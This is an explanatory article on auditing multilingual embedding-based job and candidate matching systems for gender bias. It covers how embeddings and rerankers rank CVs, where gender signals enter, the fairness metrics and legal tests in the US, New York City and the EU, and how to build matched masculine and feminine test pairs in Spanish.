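# Auditing multilingual job and candidate matching systems for gender bias

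## How text embeddings match people and jobs, and where gender enters

Job and candidate matching systems are programs that compare descriptions of people with descriptions of work and sort them by fit. A recruiter can enter a vacancy to get a list of CVs, and a job seeker can upload a CV to get a list of vacancies. Employers, staffing agencies and job boards use these programs mainly because a single vacancy can bring in hundreds of applications. An auditor testing for gender bias checks whether a person's place on the list would change if the same CV belonged to a woman instead of a man. Gender usually enters the system through the text rather than as a separate field.

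Older systems searched for keywords, which works badly when two people use different words for the same job. For example, a French client may want a "Conducteur PL" while the suitable CV has "heavy goods vehicle driver", which has no words in common with the request. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) takes this example from the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Many newer systems instead use text embeddings to compare approximate meanings.

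### From a text to a shortlist

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. According to Hugging Face's *Multilingual-E5-base*, the public description page of one widely used model, every text gets 768 numbers, whether it is a two-word job title or a full CV. The model cuts off everything after the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching*, report that job ads and member profiles on LinkedIn average 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, and they built their system on a model that accepts longer texts. A 512-token model would use only the opening of such a profile, and the name appears in the opening of a CV.

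The usual score for how close two embeddings are is cosine similarity. For a query $q$ (the text one searches with) and a document $d$ from the corpus (the collection that the system ranks), it is

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

To compute cosine similarity, we multiply the two vectors number by number, add up the products and divide the sum by the lengths of both vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

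The system then ranks the CVs by comparing their embeddings with the vacancy's. It computes and stores the CV embeddings in advance, so a new vacancy requires only one new embedding and many quick comparisons. *ConFit v2* (2025) describes an earlier version of its method as ranking thousands of CVs or jobs in milliseconds. A cut-off then limits which candidates go further. For example, the recruiter looks at the first ten, or the software passes the first hundred to another stage. Practical filters also shorten the list. At ManpowerGroup, these cover distance, availability, certificates and clients' exclusion lists.

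The same method also matches in the other direction, with the CV as the query and the vacancies as the corpus. LinkedIn uses one model for job ads, profiles and CVs. If the system embeds a text the same way whether it is the query or part of the corpus, a given CV and vacancy have the same cosine similarity in both directions, but that score is ranked against different texts. A candidate search ranks the CV against other people's CVs, so a lower score can mean that its owner misses out on an interview. A job recommendation ranks the vacancy against other vacancies for one person, so the same lower score means that this person never sees the ad.

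One gendered word can change a CV's match score. In an invented example, a Spanish school wants a maths teacher, and the recruiter reads the top ten CVs. One CV has the job title "profesor", the masculine form. An auditor changes only that word, to the feminine "profesora", and the score falls by 0.01. The two CVs are a matched pair, meaning two versions of one text that differ only in a gender signal.

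| Place | With "profesor" | With "profesora" |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | CV A, 0.845 | CV A, 0.845 |
| 10 | **test CV, 0.842** | CV B, 0.840 |
| 11 | CV B, 0.840 | CV C, 0.838 |
| 12 | CV C, 0.838 | CV D, 0.836 |
| 13 | CV D, 0.836 | CV E, 0.833 |
| 14 | CV E, 0.833 | **test CV, 0.832** |
| 15 | CV F, 0.829 | CV F, 0.829 |

The candidate drops from place 10 to place 14 and off the shortlist. If the CV had ranked second, 0.03 ahead of the third, the same 0.01 loss would not have changed its place. The effect depends on how close together the scores are around the cut-off, and embedding scores tend to be close together. Scores from Multilingual-E5-base cluster between about 0.7 and 1.0, and its developers advise users to look only at the order.

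*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) compared more than 500 CVs with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. CVs from the right occupation scored on average only 0.0437 higher than CVs from the wrong one, so a gap of 0.01 would be nearly a quarter of that difference. Each model has its own scale, however, so a raw score gap means very little until someone converts it into places on a list. When Yashwant and colleagues fine-tuned their embedding model, the mean match score rose from 52.7 to 73.5 out of 100, while the share of candidates that an independent language-model judge scored above its threshold of 60 went from 88.1% to 88.6%.

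### Rerankers, and what current systems consist of

Many systems use a second, slower model, called a reranker, to reorder the top of the first ranking. The common type, the cross-encoder, takes the vacancy and one CV together and produces a single score for the pair. It can therefore relate a particular requirement to a particular line of the CV, which two separately computed embeddings cannot do. However, the model must run in full for every pair, and it produces nothing that can be stored for the next vacancy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a typical setup in which keyword search fetches 100 candidates and the cross-encoder picks the best ten. *An Efficient Long-Context Ranking Architecture With Calibrated LLM Distillation* (Jouanneau, Jouffroy and Palyart, 2026) describes a two-stage design at Malt, a European marketplace with over 850,000 freelancers, where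 running a heavy model on everyone for each project is impractical.

An audit therefore needs to test each stage separately. A reranker can shrink or widen a gender gap within the hundred CVs it receives, but it cannot recover a CV that the embedding model ranked 104th.

Many systems also run a keyword search alongside the embeddings, because embeddings handle licence codes and similar short tokens poorly. ManpowerGroup merges the two lists by reciprocal rank fusion. Each CV gets $1/(k+\text{rank})$ points from each list, with $k$ commonly set at 60, and the sums decide the order. In the teacher example, falling from place 10 to place 14 would lower the CV's score by $1/70-1/74$, or about 0.0008 points. Whether that matters again depends on the CVs ranked near it. Keyword search also has a gender problem in some languages, because a program that compares strings of letters treats "profesora"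 and "profesor" as different words unless an earlier step reduces both to one dictionary form.

The entries to TalentCLEF 2026, a public competition in language technology for human resources, show roughly which components developers now combine. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve teams that described their systems for ranking CVs in English and Spanish. The systems are built around embedding models. Several teams added keyword search and merged the rankings, and nine of the twelve used a reranker, which in four cases was a general-purpose language model. Most components are off-the-shelf models, such as multilingual E5, the job-title model JobBERT-V3, or rerankers from the family introduced in *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025). At least one deployed system, ManpowerGroup's, has much the same design. It merges embedding and keyword results, then applies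 a cross-encoder.

Builders commonly judge such a ranking by mean average precision (MAP), a score from 0 to 1 for how well it puts relevant items first. For each query, one calculates the share of relevant results down to each relevant item and averages those shares. If the only two relevant CVs rank first and fourth, the query scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. MAP is the mean of these scores over all queries. It does not take gender into account, but it is worth reporting beside any bias score, because a system that returned the same random list for every query would treat men and women identically and still be worthless. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) reports both.

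### How contrastive training pulls matching texts together

An ordinary language model does not place a vacancy near a suitable CV. Contrastive training produces that arrangement. The developer collects pairs of texts that belong together, feeds them to the model in batches, and adjusts the model so that each text lies closer to its own partner than to everyone else's partner in the batch. For a query $q$ with partner $d^+$ and the other texts $d_j^-$, the usual loss, which training tries to make small, is

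$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s(q,d_j^-)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$, the temperature, is a constant that the developer picks. The fraction works like a probability that the right partner wins. Raising it means pulling $d^+$ in and pushing the others out, and the push is strongest on the wrong texts that lie nearest.

The formula also explains why the scores are bunched together. The E5 models use a temperature of 0.01, so a lead of 0.01 in cosine similarity multiplies the odds in favour of the right partner by $e$, about 2.7, and a lead of 0.05 multiplies them by almost 150. Such small differences are enough to drive the loss down, so training does not need to spread the scores further, and the ranking then depends on them.

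Past behaviour gets into the model through what the developer counts as a pair. Yashwant and colleagues paired North American job orders with the CVs of candidates who had progressed towards a hire. They warn that these outcomes also reflect clients' preferences and candidates who failed to turn up. At LinkedIn, a pair was a job and a member who had applied for it. If warehouses have mostly hired men to drive forklifts, or few women have applied, the positive pairs contain mostly men's CVs. Training then pulls forklift vacancies towards whatever those CVs have in common, including hobbies and phrasing. At Malt, Jouanneau and colleagues moved away from interaction histories partly because they can reinforce stereotypes. They had a language model grade the matches instead, but acknowledge that such a model can introduce biases from its own training data.

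The best-known case is a screening tool that Amazon built from its hiring history and later scrapped. The tool marked down CVs that named women's colleges or contained the word "women" (*The Resume Paradox*, 2023).

### Several languages in one space

A multilingual model puts texts in different languages into one space, so a Spanish CV can be close to an English vacancy. This allows cross-lingual matching, which ranks texts in one language against a query in another. The simplest way to train such a model is to include translations among the training pairs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings*, trained the E5 models on about a billion text pairs, of which 160 million came from a translation collection; the rest were pairs such as a headline and its article. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) also applies a contrastive loss to sentences and their translations. Pairs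 within one language are not enough, and *MIMO* (2026) attributes the remaining gap between languages to training mostly on such pairs.

In *Multilingual JobBERT for Cross-Lingual Job Title Matching*, Decorte, De Lange and Van Hautte (2025) built JobBERT-V3 from 5.3 million English job ads, each with a title and a list of skills. They used a language model to translate the titles into German, Spanish and Chinese, then used contrastive training to pair titles with skills. Since "Software Developer" and "Softwareentwickler" share a skill list, the model learns to give them similar embeddings. On test data, its mean average precision (MAP) was 0.533 for matching English titles to other English titles and only slightly lower, at 0.498, for matching English titles to German ones.

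When a pool mixes languages, a model can rank the right document far too low. Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment*, searched a pool of English passages and their translations. Most models ranked unrelated English passages above the right passage in the language of the question. With Chinese questions, the lower-ranked of the right passage's two versions came at rank 651 on average for a multilingual E5 model, compared with about 53 with English questions. These were general reading passages, not CVs, but a pool of Spanish and English CVs mixes languages in the same way. An auditor who finds that women rank lower in such a pool has to check first whether women were more likely than men to write in Spanish.

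Some systems avoid the shared space. ManpowerGroup has a language model rewrite vacancies and CVs as structured English text before embedding them. This turns "Conducteur PL", which is grammatically masculine, into "heavy goods vehicle driver", which has no gender. The fields for candidates are role, skills, expertise, education and domains, so there is no field for a name. The text that reaches the embedding model can therefore carry different gender signals from the original CV, and an audit has to establish which text the model receives.

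### The gender signals in the texts

The following signals can survive into that text.

- First names. Wilson and Caliskan put different names at the top of otherwise identical CVs, and that was their whole intervention.
- Pronouns and explicit labels. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes test CVs that differ in "(He/him)" or "(She/her)" after the name, or in the word "male" before a job title.
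- Gendered job titles, such as "salesman" and "waitress" in English. Spanish and German have them for most occupations.
- Clubs, volunteering and hobbies. The test material in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) marks anonymised CVs this way: a rugby captaincy and weightlifting for a white man, Bharatanatyam dance and sewing for a Tamil woman.
- Career gaps. Women take more parental leave than men in most countries, so a missing year, or a line that explains it, is a hint. It is a weak one, because men have gaps too. It is also awkward to test, since removing the gap adds a year of experience.
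- Word choice, meaning the verbs, adverbs and turns of phrase in which people describe their work.

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, measured how much gender information remains in CVs after names and pronouns are deleted. From 709,000 CVs sent to eight American IT firms, they built a sample of 348,000 in which each man was matched with a woman who had a similar amount of experience, the same degree and field, and similar skills. They then trained classifiers to tell the men's CVs from the women's and scored them by the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that, given a random woman's CV and a random man's, a classifier rates the woman's CV as more likely to be a woman's. Guessing scores 0.5.

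A simple word-counting classifier scored 0.85 at predicting applicants' gender from the full text. Its score fell to 0.78 without names, e-mail addresses and links, and to 0.75 after words like "waitress" and then hobbies were also removed. A stronger model that takes context into account scored 0.82 on the same stripped text. Its predictive words included "overhauled" and "forklift" for men, and "volunteered" and "collaboratively" for women. Because of the matching, this is strong evidence that the remaining gender signal does not come only from differences in occupation, at least for IT applicants in the United States.

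*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports a similar result for German CVs written by language models. After anonymisation and neutral rewording, a classifier still identified the gender correctly in 82.5% of ChatGPT's CVs and 87.7% of Gemini's, but in only 67% of those from a small Qwen model. These figures describe how the language models write, not how German women and men write.

A classifier's ability to recover gender does not show that a ranking depends on it. Parasurama and Sedoc hold that this dependence requires both a skewed source of training data and a model that can tell the genders apart. They also mention a way it can arise without hiring data. Job ads have gendered wording too, so a system that ranks by text similarity may match an ad in masculine language to men's CVs simply because the wording is similar.

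### Three types of language

How much gender information a job title carries depends on the language. García-Sardiña and colleagues use an established division of languages into three types. In a grammatical gender language, such as Spanish or German, every noun has a gender, and most job titles have a masculine and a feminine form. In a natural gender language, such as English, gender shows mainly in pronouns and a few words. In a genderless language, such as Turkish or Finnish, neither nouns nor pronouns mark gender.

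| Language | Type | A woman who teaches | A man who teaches | "She" / "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | grammatical gender | profesora | profesor | ella / él |
| German | grammatical gender | Lehrerin | Lehrer | sie / er |
| English | natural gender | teacher | teacher | she / he |
| Turkish | genderless | öğretmen | öğretmen | o / o |

The boundaries between these language types are not sharp. García-Sardiña and colleagues translated 104 English job titles into four grammatical gender languages, once for a man and once for a woman. The two forms differed for 99 titles in German, 81 in Spanish, 75 in Portuguese and 60 in French. They corrected only the Spanish by hand, so the other counts are approximate. Turkish has no grammatical gender, but it does have a few gendered compounds, such as "iş adamı" for businessman and "iş kadını" for businesswoman, and most Turkish first names indicate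 gender as clearly as English ones do.

Job titles in Spanish and German can show a person's gender, so a CV may repeat that information with every job it lists, and an audit that changes only names will miss much of it. Turkish has almost no gendered job titles, so changing only the titles would leave a Turkish CV nearly the same.

Cross-lingual matching compares job titles from languages that mark gender with titles from languages that don't. The English title "teacher" has no gender, but the training data determine how close its embedding is to those of the Spanish "profesor" and "profesora". In Decorte and colleagues' sample translations for JobBERT-V3, "Software Developer" becomes "Softwareentwickler" in German and "Desarrollador de Software" in Spanish, both masculine. If the millions of other titles were translated the same way, the training data pair feminine forms with the relevant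 skills far less often than masculine forms. Translation at the time of use carries the same risk. García-Sardiña and colleagues note that machine translation from a language without gender marking into one that has it picks a single form, typically following stereotypes, so a Turkish "öğretmen" (teacher) may enter a Spanish ranking with a gender that nothing in the original CV supports.

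## Deciding which fairness and legal tests apply

Before building any test data, an auditor has to decide what counts as bias. At least three definitions are reasonable, and a system can be biased under one but not another, so two careful audits of the same software can reach opposite conclusions. The legal tests don't settle what counts as bias, because each covers only part of the question.

### Three questions about one shortlist

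In a matched-pair test, also called a counterfactual test, an auditor changes only the gender signal in a CV and checks whether the result changes. The system passes if $D(x_w)=D(x_m)$, where $x_w$ and $x_m$ are the woman's and man's versions of the CV, and $D(x)$ is 1 if the system shortlists CV $x$ and 0 if it does not.

The auditor can instead compare how often the system shortlists women and men. Equal rates are known as demographic parity. The usual summary is the selection-rate ratio, also called the impact ratio, which divides the lower group's rate by the higher group's:

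$$R=\frac{\min(s_w,\,s_m)}{\max(s_w,\,s_m)}$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_m$ are the shares of women and men that the system selects. A ratio of 1 means equal rates.

Finally, the auditor can look only at qualified people and check whether the system finds the same share of women as of men. This is equal opportunity:

$$P(D=1\mid \text{qualified woman})=P(D=1\mid \text{qualified man})$$

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. A system that shortlists exactly those 60 people satisfies equal opportunity because it selects every qualified applicant. It can also pass the matched-pair test, because changing the name on a CV does not change the qualifications listed. But it selects 40% of the men and 20% of the women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.5. The table compares this with two other ways of choosing from the same pool.

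| Rule | Men / women selected | Does changing only the name matter? | Selection-rate ratio | Qualified men / women found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take everyone qualified | 40 / 20 | No | 0.50 | 100% / 100% |
| Take the best 30 men and the best 30 women | 30 / 30 | Yes | 1.00 | 75% / 100% |
| Take everyone qualified who has no career gap | 36 / 12 | No | 0.33 | 90% / 60% |

In the last row, 4 of the 40 qualified men and 8 of the 20 qualified women are assumed to have a career gap. The rule ignores names but still excludes two in five of the qualified women.

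A little algebra shows why the conflict is hard to avoid. Let $p_m$ and $p_w$ be the shares of men and women who are qualified. Suppose the system selects a share $t$ of qualified people and a share $u$ of unqualified people, whatever their gender. Each group's selection rate is then $tp+u(1-p)$, and the gap between the groups is

$$s_m-s_w=(t-u)(p_m-p_w)$$

If $p_m$ and $p_w$ differ, the gap disappears only when $t=u$, meaning the system selects unqualified and qualified people at the same rate. Avoiding this requires treating unqualified men and women differently. In the example, a longer shortlist with all 60 qualified people and 20 unqualified women has a ratio of 1 and satisfies equal opportunity, but the 60 unqualified men left off could fairly object.

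### What each test catches and misses

The great advantage of matched pairs is that they isolate the effect of gender. An auditor can also run them before the system has ranked any real applicants, without knowing anyone's gender or deciding who is qualified. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave language models pairs of invented candidates with the same education and work history but different names, and asked for a yes or no on giving each a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, approved only the man in 1,750 of 48,048 pairs and only the woman in 827.

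The answer changed in 5.4% of pairs, but the overall selection rates for men and women differed by only 1.92 percentage points because many of the changes cancelled out. If equal numbers of changes had favored men and women, the selection rates would have been equal, even though changing the name would still have changed the outcome for thousands of candidates. An auditor should therefore report both the share of pairs in which the answer changed and the difference in selection rates.

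The matched-pair test covers only the signal that the auditor changes. Parasurama and Sedoc's classifier could still tell men's CVs from women's after names, gendered words and hobbies were removed. A name swap leaves the rest of the wording the same in both versions, so a system that marks down phrasing typical of women can pass. The career-gap rule in the table passes for the same reason.

Comparing selection rates picks up such indirect effects, whatever their source, and doesn't require judging who is qualified. But it does not distinguish a biased ranking from a real difference between the men and women who applied, since either can produce a ratio of 0.5. An employer can also reach a perfect ratio by interviewing women it does not intend to hire.

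Combining the two methods rules out differences in qualifications as the cause of a gap in selection rates. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes taking the top 10% of name-swapped CVs for each job description and comparing selection rates. Since only the names differed, the result shows only how names affect selection.

Equal opportunity comes closest to what an employer presumably wants from a shortlist, but it needs a trustworthy record of who is qualified, and often the only record is past hiring. Suppose that 40 of the 100 women in the example could do the job, but the managers who labelled the data recognised only 20 of them. If the system finds only those 20, the audit reports that it found 100% of qualified women when the true figure is 50%. The test works better with labels from people who assess the CVs afresh without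 seeing gender, though this is expensive, and the persistence of gendered wording suggests that gender is hard to hide fully.

### The four-fifths rule in the United States

The best-known numerical test comes from American law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This threshold is not firm in either direction. Smaller differences can count if they are both statistically and practically significant, and how much weight the threshold deserves is disputed.

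The ratio also depends on how many people the employer selects. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their match scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. If the employer selects the top half of the pool, it takes 54% of the men and 46% of the women, a ratio of 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. If it selects only about the top 5%, the rates are 6.1% and 4.0%, a ratio of 0.66, which fails. Raghavan and Kim include selectivity among the rule's limits in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths” Rule*.

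A low ratio does not by itself make a system illegal. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, allows claims over practices that look neutral but fall more heavily on one group. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of such a claim:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity.
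2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would have caused less disparity.

The system that took everyone qualified would therefore fail the four-fifths rule but have a good defence at the second step. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) makes job requirements the central question for any screening device. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII.

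The rule's official standing is now weak. It belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on law, concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to the employer's likely intent. The office's opinion would also let employers defend a practice merely by showing that it rationally serves a valid business purpose. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private and state-law claims.

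The EEOC plans to withdraw its own interpretive part of the guidelines. According to the law firm Ogletree, the agency scheduled a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, but no final rule seems to have followed by early December. The withdrawal may matter less than it appears to, because under Title VII the EEOC can make binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, as its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* acknowledges. Ogletree adds that the withdrawal would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines, and that courts may still find them persuasive. An auditor working for an American employer should therefore keep calculating the ratio.

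The legal tests can conflict, as the mathematical ones do. Title VII also forbids intentional discrimination, and since 1991 it has expressly prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by sex. An employer that raises a low ratio by adding points to women's match scores therefore risks a claim under these rules, and its system would also fail the matched-pair test. The Office of Legal Counsel's argument centres on the pressure this conflict puts on employers. It cites a case in which the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results.

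### New York City's Local Law 144

Unlike federal law, New York City law requires audits before anyone complains. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer or agency must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. A vendor can arrange the audit, but the employer or agency remains responsible for compliance.

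The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. If the tool selects people, the ratio compares selection rates. If it scores them, the ratio compares the share of each group scoring above the median of the whole sample. For match scores, this median cutoff can understate the disparity. In the bell-curve example, the published ratio would be 0.85 even if the employer interviewed only the top 5%, where the ratio is 0.66.

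The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a figure of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the figure could help someone suing under another law. The audit normally uses historical data, which can come from several employers, and a pooled ratio can hide a large gap at one of them. The law also protects only people who have applied for a specific position, so it doesn't cover a recruiter's search through a database of CVs or a job board's recommendations, two of the main uses of embedding-based matching.

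New York City's enforcement of its bias audit law has been weak. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city relies mainly on complaints. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller re-examined 32 companies that the city's enforcement department had already reviewed. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential ones. Wilson and Caliskan criticise the law for letting firms that use software alongside human decision-makers judge for themselves whether they are exempt. A company that decides its recruiters merely consult the ranking publishes no bias audit, so the absence of one on its website does not prove a violation.

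### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk. This includes systems that place targeted job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, or evaluate candidates, so it clearly covers CV ranking and also covers some job recommendation. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

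The provider, usually the company that develops the system, will have most of the duties. It must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Its technical documentation must describe the tests it ran, including the metrics for potentially discriminatory effects. For recruitment systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. The employer, as deployer, must monitor the system's operation, keep its logs for at least six months, tell candidates that it is in use and assign trained people to oversee it.

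The Act doesn't set a fairness metric or a threshold. A provider could choose a test such as matched pairs, selection rates or equal opportunity, though technical standards may narrow that choice later. This flexibility suits a multilingual audit, but it also lets a provider choose a test that its system passes.

European applicants still have some legal protection despite the postponement. EU equal-treatment law already bans treating a person less favourably because of sex than someone else "would be treated" in a comparable situation. A matched pair is a practical way to construct that hypothetical person. The law also bans neutral practices that put one sex at a particular disadvantage without good justification, and selection rates are more useful evidence for identifying those.

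### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California, is the lawsuit to watch. Workday sells personnel software, and one of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares a CV with a job posting. In June 2026 the judge let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The proposed classes allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

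Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings that Workday made on 10 November. The company opposes class certification and wants the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim. Workday describes itself as a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. It also contends that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people in the group. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

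Workday says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That is weak evidence of no effect, since most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A better comparison would use selection rates at the stage where the feature ranks people, which requires records of whom it scored and what happened to them. Workday also says that the data in the case do not contain applicants' ages. An auditor who wants results to be useful in a dispute should therefore record which component was active, and for which applicants.

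### Where language and matched pairs fit

None of these tests was designed for a system that reads several languages.

| Test | What the auditor compares | Pass mark | Matched pairs | Separate results by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | Selection rates of actual applicants | 0.8, as a rule of thumb | Not part of the test | Not required |
| Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race or ethnicity, and both | None | Not required | Not required |
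| EU AI Act | Bias in data and results, by the provider's own methods | None | Allowed, not required | Not named, but data must suit the setting |

The AI Act comes closest to covering language. It requires data to reflect the geographical and contextual setting in which the provider intends the system to be used. A provider selling in Spain and Germany would struggle to argue that English test CVs alone meet that requirement. Matched pairs are also relevant to American law, outside the four-fifths rule. Intentional discrimination means treating someone worse "because of" sex, and courts often ask whether the outcome would have changed if the person had been of a different sex. It is less clear how they will treat an embedding model that nobody designed to use gender.

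An audit that doesn't separate applicants by language can miss a serious gender disparity. Suppose an employer receives 800 CVs in English and 200 in Spanish, half of each from women. The system selects 20% of both men and women who write in English. Among those who write in Spanish, it selects 20 of the 100 men and 10 of the 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5. Across all 1,000 applicants, it selects 100 of 500 men and 90 of 500 women. The overall ratio is 0.9, which is above four-fifths, so neither the American rule nor the New York audit requires further analysis.

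## Building matched test data in several languages

An auditor can use matched pairs to test Spanish, German and English texts separately, but writing the pairs in a language with grammatical gender requires changing more than the name. If the woman's version contains a grammar mistake or lists slightly different skills, a lower score may have nothing to do with gender. Job titles are the easiest place to start because they are short and a person can check every one.

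### Job titles

García-Sardiña and colleagues began with a public set of English job titles that already had labels showing which titles match. Those labels carry over to the translations, so nobody has to judge the matches again in each language. The procedure has five steps:

1. Put each English title into two short sentences, "He is: {job_title}." and "She is: {job_title}.", and machine-translate both. The pronoun stops the translator from falling back on the stereotypical form.
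2. Delete the translated "He is" or "She is", keep the job title and record its gender.
3. Convert the titles to lowercase and remove duplicates. For example, "lawyer" and "attorney" both become "abogada" in the Spanish feminine, so only one stays.
4. Where the masculine and feminine versions are identical, merge them and label the title neutral. In Portuguese, a "data analyst" of either gender is an "analista de dados".
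5. Have people who speak the language correct the result.

Removing duplicates can break pairs. Two English titles may share a feminine translation but have different masculine ones, so deleting the repeated feminine form leaves a masculine title without a partner. It is safer to remove a pair only when both forms match those of another pair. Lowercasing also makes the German titles differ from those in real CVs, because German capitalises nouns. This affects both genders equally, but an auditor may want to test the normal spelling as well.

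Without that last step, the German, French and Portuguese titles are raw Google Translate output, which could contain two kinds of error. Google Translate may have returned the masculine form twice, so that a title with a feminine form is labelled neutral. Or it may have used different words for the man and the woman, such as "coach" and "instructor", so that the pair differs in meaning as well as gender.

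The languages differ widely in how many titles are neutral:

| Language | Query pairs | Neutral queries | Corpus pairs | Neutral corpus titles | Corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 99 | 5 | 2,264 | 201 | No |
| Spanish | 81 | 23 | 2,052 | 557 | Yes |
| Portuguese | 75 | 29 | 1,703 | 899 | No |
| French | 60 | 44 | 1,566 | 985 | No |

These numbers matter when an auditor averages the results. A neutral title is the same query for a woman and a man, so the system returns the same ranking twice, and a score for how similar the two rankings are will be a perfect 1. Suppose there are $p$ gendered pairs with an average similarity of $g$, and $n$ neutral titles. The average over all of them is

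$$\frac{pg+n}{p+n}$$

If $g$ is 0.90 in every language, the overall average is 0.905 in German and 0.942 in French. The system would look less biased in French even though it reacts equally strongly to gendered endings in both languages. García-Sardiña and colleagues average over "all queries" without stating whether these include the neutral ones, so it is unclear how comparable their French and German averages are. The simplest solution is to average only the gendered pairs and report the number of neutral titles beside the result.

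The job titles in the corpus also need to stay the same when the query's gender changes. García-Sardiña and colleagues ran both the masculine and feminine queries against a corpus with masculine titles in one test and feminine titles in another. If the corpus had changed gender along with the query, a system that mostly matched word endings could have produced two very similar rankings and looked fair.

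TalentCLEF's 2025 edition also dealt with job titles but involved much more human work. In *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2025*, Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues (2025) describe taking titles from real vacancies and from applicants' most recent jobs. They removed company names, places and job codes but kept typing errors, because real data contain them. Annotators judged which titles matched, and a review changed 28.4% of the initial matches. Professional linguists then translated the English titles by hand, writing masculine, feminine and neutral forms for Spanish and German where these applied.

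The two accounts may describe some of the same data. The 2025 development set has 185 queries and 4,661 corpus titles in Spanish, and 203 and 4,729 in German, the same totals as in García-Sardiña and colleagues' sets. But the German titles come from linguists in one account and from Google Translate in the other, so anyone who reuses them should have a German speaker check them first. The pairs may also need rebuilding, because TalentCLEF's *Description of the Corpus* for the 2025 edition lists only an identifier and a job title for each query in the development files, with no label for gender.

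### One CV line from masculine to feminine

In a full CV, gender also appears in the words around the job title. Spanish adjectives, and participles that work like adjectives, must agree with the person they describe. Take this invented line from a male teacher's CV:

> **Profesor titulado** de matemáticas, **organizado** y responsable; **nombrado tutor** en 2019, he coordinado un equipo de ocho profesores.

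In English, this is "Qualified maths teacher, organised and responsible; appointed tutor in 2019, I have coordinated a team of eight teachers." The feminine version is:

> **Profesora titulada** de matemáticas, **organizada** y responsable; **nombrada tutora** en 2019, he coordinado un equipo de ocho profesores.

Five words change, and several others that look as if they might need changing stay the same.

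| Masculine | Feminine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Profesor** | **Profesora** | The candidate's job title |
| **titulado** | **titulada** | Describes the candidate |
| **organizado** | **organizada** | Describes the candidate |
| responsable | responsable | Has one form for both genders |
| **nombrado** | **nombrada** | Participle describing the candidate |
| **tutor** | **tutora** | The candidate's other job title |
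| he coordinado | he coordinado | A participle after "he" (I have) never changes |
| un equipo | un equipo | "Equipo" (team) is masculine whoever leads it |
| ocho profesores | ocho profesores | Refers to other people |

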